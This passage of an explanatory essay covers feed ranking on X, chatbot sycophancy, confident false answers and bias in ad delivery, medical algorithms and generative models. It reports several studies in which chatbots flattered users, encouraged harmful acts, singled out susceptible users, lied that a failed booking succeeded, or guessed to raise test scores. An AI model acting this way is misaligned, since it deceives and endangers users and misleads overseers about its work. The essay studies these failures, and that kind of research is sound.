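Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Ranking cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27 to 11 per cent and raised the share from political activists from 22 to 27 per cent. Some participants who had just switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists it showed them, and these accounts would stay in their feeds even if they switched back. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in those of people who had never switched. Taking ranking away from established users had no such effect,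 because they kept following the same accounts.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. Only 556 of the people who began with the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed, and following new accounts may have accompanied the change in opinion without causing it. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to ranking. Those in the study were slightly older and better educated. The results held after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers could not adjust for personality. Still, on the political questions in the table, people who had used ranking for seven weeks gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along, as one would expect if the effect appears early and lasts.

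The Meta result is therefore narrower than it seemed. Giving established users a chronological feed for a few weeks probably won't change their politics, which matters to anyone proposing it as a quick remedy before an election. But the result doesn't show that ranking never influenced them, because the effects of earlier ranking, such as the connections they made through it, could persist after the feed changes.

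These experiments also don't show what a platform without any ranking would be like. Everyone else still had the ranked feed, so politicians and activists had the same reasons as before to write posts that would do well in it. Other ways of ranking may also have different effects. A later experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in X feeds did change how people felt about the opposing party.

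### Did anyone at X intend this?

Gauthier and colleagues randomised only which feed people saw, so their experiment can't show why X's engineers ranked posts as they did, or whether Elon Musk had the feed adjusted to suit his politics. Musk had owned X for more than six months when the experiment began, and he publicly endorsed Trump a year later. However, the researchers cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company.

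Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, offers another explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He argues that the system promotes whatever engages people, and that the most engaging political posts there at the time happened to be conservative. Posts in the ranked feed did have nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. Mosleh and colleagues also found no general advantage for right-wing news across the seven networks. News got more engagement on networks where most of the news people shared had the same political leaning.

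X could help settle the matter by releasing the scores of conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If the scores matched, users' reactions would account for the conservative advantage. If conservative posts still scored higher, some other part of the system would be raising their scores, though that could also be unintended.

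## How do chatbots come to give harmful answers that nobody trained them to give?

Users' reactions shape chatbots as well as feeds. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings to help train a GPT-4o update. It withdrew the update in April 2025 because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

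### Changes that looked good separately

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

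An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about his plan to put his savings into a café, and the model can honestly list the problems or flatter him. The primary signal rates the honest answer 0.80 and the flattering one 0.50, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback rates them 0.40 and 0.90. The developer gives this feedback 30 per cent of the total weight. The developer also lets the model use its memory of the user, which makes the flattery more convincing and raises its primary rating to 0.60.

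| Version | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| With thumbs only | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| With memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| With both | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so separate tests would find nothing wrong. With both, training makes the flattering answer more likely.

OpenAI's tests of the finished model also missed the problem. The automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style but didn't identify the problem as flattery. The small trial with users went well, but OpenAI judges these trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which is much the same measure it had just trained the model on. A model that had become better at winning approval would therefore naturally pass.

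OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night its staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI knows what it changed in GPT-4o, how the tests turned out and how the finished model behaved, but it is less sure what caused the sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, in a fuller account, OpenAI attributed it to the combination of changes, but called this an "early assessment" and said only that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general. Retraining the model without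 the user ratings would have tested their effect directly, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

### Training a chatbot on simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested what happens when a chatbot is trained mainly on user ratings. Carroll and Dragan, who both worked on it, had also written the paper on recommenders that gain by shifting their users' preferences.

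The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated users and rated the chatbot's answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on these ratings.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some simulated users told the chatbot, as they might tell a therapist, that they wanted to steal or take drugs. They rewarded encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. Others asked it to book a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the users couldn't see. They disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

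In those runs, every user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible, and the chatbot learned to give those users harmful advice and everyone else sensible advice. Training would favour this because it earns the highest average rating. Suppose a good rating counts +1 and a bad one −1. Sensible advice for everybody earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, harmful advice for everybody earns −0.96, and harmful advice for only the susceptible 2 per cent earns 1.00. A developer who saw only the average would take the rise from 0.96 to 1.00 as an improvement.

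The chatbot could identify susceptible users without a list because the background text it received described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the groups differed in other ways.

Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original model.

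The experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers instructed to reward harmful answers. The results therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real people give them. The paper concedes that one of its scenarios is unrealistic, the one in which users try something harmful, enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly. The models were also small, although a larger one, with 27 billion parameters, behaved the same way.

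The GPT-4o episode makes it more plausible that real users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. But OpenAI mixed those ratings with other signals, and its account doesn't suggest that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable people.

### What sycophantic answers do to people

Several randomised experiments published in 2026 measured how sycophantic chatbots affect users. Their results differ partly because some compared these chatbots with a disapproving chatbot, some with a neutral one, and some with no chatbot at all.

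Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had answered yes to all of them. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The models also responded to statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the act, an average of 47 per cent endorsed it. A typical model took a clear side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of the full set.

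The researchers then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot was sycophantic afterwards felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

The other participants had a chatbot that disapproved of what they had done, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral answers as approval.

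Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, most of their 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for advice as to ask friends and family. These effects are small, and the sycophantic group spent just as much time with other people and was no less intellectually humble. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. The effect Cheng found might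 therefore be smaller when measured against a neutral chatbot, although the two studies used different questions.

The most reassuring results come from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which compared people with and without a chatbot. The 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Before deciding, each person said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that it would push them apart.

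The likely explanation is that even slanted advice contained facts and objections that people had not considered. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but participants still ended up no further apart than those without a chatbot. This is good evidence against the idea that any flattery makes advice harmful. It is less informative about cases like a woman asking whether to cut off her sister, because the chatbot has only her side of the story and few outside facts to add.

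### Do people want to be flattered?

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, by contrast, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

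People may want sympathy in a quarrel and information about an investment. The ordinary chatbot in the investment study was also already fairly sycophantic, and it resembled the average of 102 other models, so developers may have reached the point where more flattery puts people off. They still have little reason to make chatbots much less flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants felt less respected by an objective chatbot than by an ordinary or sycophantic one. They left 13.9 per cent of the objective discussions less confident in their opinion, compared with 3.6 per cent of the ordinary ones. Some of them may have been right to lose confidence, but people are unlikely to give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that makes them less sure of their opinion.

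### Delusions and self-harm

No ethics board would let researchers test whether a chatbot can make people psychotic or suicidal, so the evidence comes from medical records, transcripts and lawsuits. None of these can show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one American medical centre. They found 28 cases (0.013 per cent) with notes of chatbot use that worsened psychotic symptoms. The chatbot mostly seemed to reinforce existing symptoms, and it appeared to trigger new ones in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode.

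The true number is probably higher, since chatbot use is recorded in the notes only if somebody mentions it. But people who are becoming ill may also talk to chatbots more, and it's impossible to tell from a doctor's notes which came first. Twenty-four of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits with that model's sycophancy, but also with growth in the number of people using chatbots and of doctors asking about them.

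OpenAI estimates that 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin (2026) put at 560,000 people in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. The estimate includes anyone who shows such signs while using ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them.

Shah and Morrin's own patient was a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. He talked at length to GPT-4o, which told him "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it also played down the possibility that he was manic and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. He refused the medication, partly because of the chatbot's advice. The transcript is solid evidence of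 what the chatbot wrote, but the chatbot's effect on his illness is uncertain, and Shah and Morrin think the drugs he had taken are the more likely cause.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest collection of transcripts, with 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. When users mentioned suicide, it usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. The researchers deliberately collected cases that had gone badly, so we can't tell how unusual the 80 per cent is without transcripts from ordinary users.

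*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest how a chatbot's agreement could strengthen a delusion even in a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that he has made a great discovery, and three independent experts, each right 80 per cent of the time, agree with him. Each agreement multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so they rise to 64 to 1, or about 98 per cent. If he instead asks a chatbot that agrees with everyone three times, its answers are not evidence, and he should still think the chance is even. But if he treats the chatbot as an expert, he will wrongly become 98 per cent confident. In the paper's simulations, users who suspected sycophancy spiralled much less often, but some still did. Simulations can show that such a spiral is possible, but not how common it is.

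The most serious claims appear in lawsuits, and the evidence for them is the least tested. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight American states sued the company in October 2026. A complaint presents one side's case, and its quotations from a chat may leave out messages that would change their meaning.

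As I read the evidence, sycophantic chatbots certainly validate some people's delusions and probably make some existing illnesses worse, but it is unclear how often they make a healthy person ill. It is also unknown whether chatbots increase or reduce suicide overall. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety compared with a waiting list, so some vulnerable people may benefit from a chatbot designed for therapy.

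### Confident false answers

A chatbot can also harm users by confidently stating something false, even if they have no opinion for it to flatter. If a user asks for an obscure person's birthday, a language model can easily produce a date because dates usually follow such questions, and a wrong date looks as plausible as the right one.

Scoring can make chatbots more likely to guess when they don't know the answer. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of getting an answer right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. A developer who chooses between models by their scores will favour the one that guesses, and a reward signal that counts only correct answers will train the model to guess.

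If each wrong answer loses a point, the guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so it is better to decline. In general, if a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing is better than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50 per cent for a penalty of one point and 75 per cent for a penalty of three.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes AA-Omniscience, a test with a penalty of this kind. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate". Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm published the following rates in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in October 2026 and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* in November.

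| Model | Developer | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each answered half of 1,000 questions correctly, Astra would give 295 false answers and Argon 20. A difference this large shows that language models don't have to guess often.

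But the rate covers only the questions a model gets wrong or declines, so a model with a lower rate can still give more false answers. A model that knows 40 per cent of the answers and guesses on 25 per cent of the rest gives 150 false answers in 1,000, while one that knows 80 per cent and guesses on 59 per cent of the rest gives 118. Some wrong answers may also be errors the model learned from its training data rather than guesses. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the older version of the test are not comparable with newer ones.

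False answers matter more when people act on them. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report, describes a test of seven chatbots that was carried out for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the American midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 per cent.

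Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Guessing can't explain all of these errors. A chatbot that gives last year's registration deadline is repeating something that used to be true. A penalty for wrong answers would help only if the model could detect that its information was old, so having the chatbot look up the current rules would be a better remedy. Whether an answer is guessed or outdated, the voter can't easily tell that it is wrong, because it sounds as confident as a correct one.

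### What chatbots share with feeds

A thumbs-up has much the same weakness as a like, because users give it before they know whether the advice was any good. The man with the café plan might be grateful a year later that a chatbot had talked him out of it, but his thumbs-down would already have counted against the honest answer. Developers of recommenders and chatbots also tend to test new versions by the same user reactions they trained the systems to produce. Williams and colleagues expect commercial incentives to shape the training of chatbots the way they shaped the training of recommenders.

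Confident false answers come from a different proxy, the test scores that developers use to stand in for knowledge. A model can raise its score by guessing, even if no user approves of its answers.

The main difference is that a recommender has to choose from what people have already made. If nobody has posted a video saying that a particular man's brain has merged with AI, no feed can show him one. A chatbot can write him a message saying so, using his own words and answering each of his doubts. It can also make false claims about its own actions, as the booking chatbot did.

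This makes harmful answers harder to find. Thousands of people may see the same disturbing video, and any of them can report it, but usually only one person reads a chatbot's answer, and that person may be the least able to recognise what is wrong with it. Shah and Morrin could examine what GPT-4o had told their patient only because he gave them the transcript.

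## How are these outcomes related to racial and gender bias in data-driven systems?

Some patterns are harmful even though no single item in them is. An advertisement for engineering jobs is harmless each time it appears, but if many more men than women see it, some women miss out on a job they never hear about. An outsider would find this harder to detect than a harmful chatbot conversation, where the transcript shows what went wrong.

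In the essay on children's videos, Bridle wrote in a parenthesis, without giving an argument, that there is a "clear line" from examples such as the violent T-shirts to racial and gender bias in data-driven systems. The claim seems plausible because an advertising platform's engineers don't set out to keep women away from engineering, just as nobody at Solid Gold Bomb thought up the slogans. But unintended outcomes can have quite different causes, so the claim depends on how the bias arises. Bias here means a systematic difference in the content a system shows or generates for different groups, or in what it grants them, whether or not anyone involved is prejudiced.

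### Advertisements that suggested an arrest

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, studied the ads that appear when someone searches for a person's name. A search for her own name, "Latanya Sweeney", brought up an ad from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. Some of the company's ads were neutral, such as "Looking for" followed by the name. Others, including the one for Sweeney, put the name in front of the word "Arrested?". The company had no arrest record for her.

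She collected first names that earlier research had linked mainly to black babies, such as DeShawn and Latoya, or mainly to white babies, such as Geoffrey and Jill. She then found 2,184 full names of real people with those first names and searched for each on Google.com and on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied the ads. The totals below are sums of her counts for each first name.

| | Reuters.com: black-identifying | Reuters.com: white-identifying | Google.com: black-identifying | Google.com: white-identifying |
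|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names searched | 835 | 1,349 | 835 | 1,349 |
| Names with an Instant Checkmate ad | 488 | 638 | 366 | 66 |
| Names whose ad mentioned arrest or a criminal record | 291 | 308 | 335 | 53 |
| Share of the ads | 60% | 48% | 92% | 80% |
| Share of all names searched | 35% | 23% | 40% | 4% |

Sweeney's best-known result is that a black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely than a white-identifying name to get an ad suggesting an arrest. The rates were 60 and 48 per cent on Reuters.com, counting only searches that brought up an ad from Instant Checkmate. Across all the names, the gap on Google.com was tenfold. Much of that gap may reflect which names Instant Checkmate had bid on, since its ads appeared only if it had bid on that exact first and last name.

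The averages also don't show how much the rates for black-identifying and white-identifying names overlapped. Among black-identifying names, 84 per cent of the ads on Reuters.com for people called Darnell suggested an arrest, compared with only 30 per cent for Aisha. Among white-identifying names, the figure was 81 per cent for Dustin and 23 per cent for Jill.

Sweeney suggested that the software might have learned the difference from the people who searched. Google let an advertiser supply several wordings for the same search. It showed them equally often at first, then showed the ones that got more clicks more often. Suppose that, beside black-identifying names, the arrest wording gets 12 clicks per thousand showings and the neutral wording gets 10, and that the rates are reversed beside white-identifying names. If the software always showed the wording with more clicks, this difference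 of two clicks per thousand would be enough to put the arrest wording beside every black-identifying name and the neutral wording beside every white-identifying one.

Such a system is trained on the clicks of the people searching, who may be employers or landlords, and the person whose name they typed has no say in the training.

However, Sweeney offered prejudiced clicks as only one possible explanation. Instant Checkmate might have supplied wording about arrests more often for black-identifying names, though its founders told her that they gave Google the same text for groups of surnames. Google's method of storing ads for quick delivery might also have favoured some wordings. Her study is strong evidence that the pattern existed, but she had no data on who clicked the ads, so she could not tell these explanations apart. The study is therefore only weak evidence that prejudiced clicks caused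 the pattern.

### A careers ad and the price of attention

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) could say more about causes in *Algorithmic Bias?* because they had the advertiser's own data. They worked with a small website about STEM careers to run a plainly worded Facebook ad in 191 countries, and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18.

Facebook showed the ad 28 per cent more often to men (2.53 million times) than to women (1.98 million times). Among people aged 35 to 44, the difference was 45 per cent. Yet women clicked on the ad almost as many times as men did (3,507 against 3,570), so they were more likely to click when they saw it. Software that had learned only from clicks on this ad should have shown it more often to women.

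The researchers ruled out a shortage of women on Facebook as the cause of the gap, since women were at least as active there as men. The number of women reached also did not depend clearly on women's employment, schooling or legal equality in each country. When the researchers counted showings instead of people, two of these measures did matter. The gap was wider in countries where more women had jobs and narrower where more girls went to secondary school. These results don't fit well with the explanation that the software had learned local sexism.

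The remaining explanation was price. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about 5 cents more per click for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. The difference was larger for women aged 25 to 44. Shops compete for these women because they do much of the household buying. At one online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were also more likely than men to add something to their basket.

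A hypothetical auction shows how this keeps a neutral ad away from women. Five men and five women each open Facebook, and advertisers bid to show each of them one ad. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The careers site bids 20 cents for each person.

| | Highest rival bids (cents) | Careers site wins at 20 cents | Average price it pays | Careers site wins at 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
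| Five men | 5, 8, 12, 15, 22 | 4 | 10 cents | 5 |
| Five women | 6, 14, 22, 26, 30 | 2 | 10 cents | 3 |

The site bid the same amount for everyone, but twice as many men as women saw its ad. The example also explains why, in the real data, the careers site paid about 12.1 cents per click for both men and women. An advertiser with a limited bid wins only the cheaper auctions, so the prices it pays can match even when women's attention generally costs more.

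Lambrecht and Tucker could not see the real auctions, and they call this explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive". In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested it better by running the same ad on Facebook and changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55 per cent of the audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45 per cent at the highest. An advertiser with a small budget apparently reaches proportionally fewer women without knowing it.

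Lambrecht and Tucker also ran small campaigns on Google's advertising network, Instagram and Twitter, and all three showed the ad to more men than women. The gap was by far the widest on Instagram, where about one in seven showings went to a woman. Men on Instagram were also more likely to click, so price was probably not the only cause.

These outcomes can occur without prejudice against women. A shampoo company can outbid a careers site for ads shown to women without having any view on who should become an engineer. The economist Gary Becker expected competition to limit discrimination, because a firm willing to hire people whom others reject can get good workers cheaply. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that competition has the opposite effect in advertising. Women are more expensive to reach because other advertisers value them, so an advertiser trying to save money reaches fewer of them.

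### Predicted relevance

Facebook considers both an advertiser's bid and how relevant it expects the ad to be to each user, so a relevant ad can beat a higher bid. This can help explain why two job ads with the same budget and target audience reach different people at the same hour.

Suppose Facebook multiplies each of our advertiser's bids in the invented auction by a relevance score. For a lumberjack job, the score is 1.25 for men and 0.5 for women, so a bid of 20 cents counts as 25 cents for a man and 10 cents for a woman. The ad now reaches all five men and one woman. For a nursing job with the scores reversed, the same bid reaches two men and three women. Facebook doesn't publish its exact method, but predicted interest and price would combine roughly this way.

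Ali and colleagues ran ads for eleven kinds of job at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. They ran five versions of each ad with different photographs, including one without people. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and an estimated 72 per cent white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85 per cent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was about 75 per cent black. Ads for cheap houses to buy reached an audience that was about 49 per cent white, compared with 27 per cent for luxury rentals.

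Facebook's software was evidently reading the image file in each ad and predicting who would be interested, rather than just reacting to the first users who clicked. To test this, the researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that users saw a white square. Across the United States, ads with the invisible "male" pictures still reached an audience that was about 58 per cent male, compared with 44 per cent for the "female" ones. Because users couldn't see the pictures, their responses to them could not explain the difference.

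The experiment doesn't show what data the software learned those predictions from. If it learned them from past users' clicks, which seems likely, then the habits of people who never saw the ad influenced who was shown it. Ali and colleagues also warn that their results describe only their own ads, and that other ads for lumberjack jobs might reach a different audience.

Later tests used more realistic job ads. According to an October 2026 Anadolu Agency interview, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* ("Discrimination in Meta's job ad algorithm confirmed in the Netherlands"), the campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed with gender-neutral words and pictures, but Facebook still showed them selectively by sex.

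Two European equality bodies have since ruled against Meta. The Dutch body concluded on 18 February 2025 that the company had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads, as MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains. France's Defender of Rights made a similar ruling on 10 October 2025, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Indirect discrimination means that a neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. It can occur without any intent to exclude, whether the cause is price or predicted relevance.

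In a defence quoted by Global Witness, Facebook says its system is meant to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". Its predictions of people's interests may well be right on average. More men than women may want to work as lumberjacks, and a company selling chainsaws would see nothing wrong with an audience that was 90 per cent male.

But a correct average for women doesn't help a woman who wants the lumber job. Ali and colleagues note that a reader can buy a magazine aimed at somebody else, whereas a Facebook user has no easy way to find the ads she isn't shown. Like the effect of an unlucky start in a feed, the error can also last, because software that seldom shows women the lumber ad learns little about which of them want the job.

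### Spending as a proxy for illness

The best-documented case of a poor proxy comes from medicine. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find people with the greatest medical needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

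Cost was used as a substitute for medical need because sick people need expensive treatment and hospitals already have the bills, but it understated black patients' needs. American hospitals and insurers spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients, by about $1,800 per patient a year in the researchers' data. Black patients had more trouble getting to a doctor, and doctors may have treated them differently once they arrived.

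Suppose the program offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost exceeds $9,000. If care costs $2,500 per chronic illness for white patients and $2,000 for black patients, a white patient qualifies with four illnesses and a black patient needs five. These costs are invented, but the real gap was similar. At the score that qualified patients automatically, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

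The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. This is stronger evidence about a cause than the advertising studies offer, because Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's scores, the bills and the medical records for the same patients. They could compare the costs the program predicted with the health needs the hospital wanted to identify.

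This case also differs from the others because somebody decided that the program should predict cost, and a colleague could have questioned that decision in a single meeting.

### Why Noble rejects the word "glitch"

In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), information and media scholar Safiya Noble describes searching Google for "black girls" at the start of the 2010s. The first page of results was full of pornography, although her query included no sexual terms. Google later changed the results.

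Noble argues that people treat a search engine like a public library, although it is an advertising business. Pornographers had money and knew how to attach popular words to their pages, so they largely determined the search results for "black girls", and the girls themselves had little influence over them. Imitation Peppa Pig videos reached the first page of YouTube's results in much the same way.

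Technology companies often describe such results as glitches in systems that otherwise work well. Noble objects that a glitch could affect anyone, while these results repeatedly harm the same groups. In 2015, for example, Google's photo software labelled two black people gorillas. If the same groups keep being harmed, a company can expect more such results and should look for them before a launch.

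A list of scandals can't prove this by itself, because journalists notice the cases that fit a familiar pattern and nobody counts the absurd results that offend no one. Sweeney's study is better evidence because she fixed her list of names before counting the ads. On Reuters.com, chance would produce a gap as large as the one she found less than once in a thousand times.

It is easier to foresee that a system may be biased than to foresee how. Someone who knew about prejudice against women in engineering might have predicted that fewer women than men would see the careers ad, but for the wrong reason. She would have expected women to click less or the gap to be larger in sexist countries, and would have missed that other advertisers, such as a shampoo company, were paying more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker add that publishing the code would probably not have helped, since a regulator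 would have found only a program that tried to keep advertisers' costs down.

Noble's objection therefore becomes more convincing with time. Google might reasonably have overlooked the arrest ads in 2012. After Sweeney published her results, a company that used past clicks to choose between "Arrested?" and a neutral wording could hardly claim that the same outcome was unexpected.

### Generated pictures and text

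Generative models learn from pictures and text that already contain stereotypes, and can exaggerate them. In Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), Nicoletti and Bass used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make more than 5,000 pictures of people in various jobs and of criminals. Women made up about 3 per cent of the judges in the pictures, compared with 34 per cent of American judges. About 70 per cent of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, although about 70 per cent of American fast-food workers were white.

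One likely reason is that image generators favour typical pictures. If 66 of every 100 photographs of judges show men, a generator that always draws the most typical judge will draw a man every time. The difference between the two wordings of the arrest ad in the example above grew in the same way. The comparison with American statistics is a little unfair, however, because the training pictures come from many countries, and photographs on the internet may underrepresent women judges.

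*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports a less familiar bias involving both age and gender. In 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women looked younger than men across thousands of jobs and social roles. American census data show no such general age gap among workers. When asked to write CVs, ChatGPT made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and it gave higher marks to older men when rating CVs.

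They also found that people who searched Google for pictures of occupations came away with stronger assumptions about the ages of men and women in those jobs. This is one part of a feedback loop in which pictures shape what people expect, and people with those expectations choose the next pictures to publish. The experiment did not test the whole loop.

Bias can also remain after the training meant to make a chatbot polite. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the writers. When the researchers asked openly about black people, the newer models mostly described them favourably. When only the dialect hinted at the writer's race, the models chose words such as "lazy" and "stupid", and matched the writers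 with less prestigious jobs.

In imaginary murder trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard American English. No court works this way, and forcing a model to choose between two sentences may exaggerate prejudices it would not express in an ordinary answer. Still, comparing the open and hidden tests shows that training with human ratings had reduced the open stereotypes but left those about dialect largely in place.

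The way developers collect ratings may help explain this. Raters can mark down an insult when they read one, but they can't tell from a single recommendation of a modest job that the model would have suggested a better one to somebody who wrote differently.

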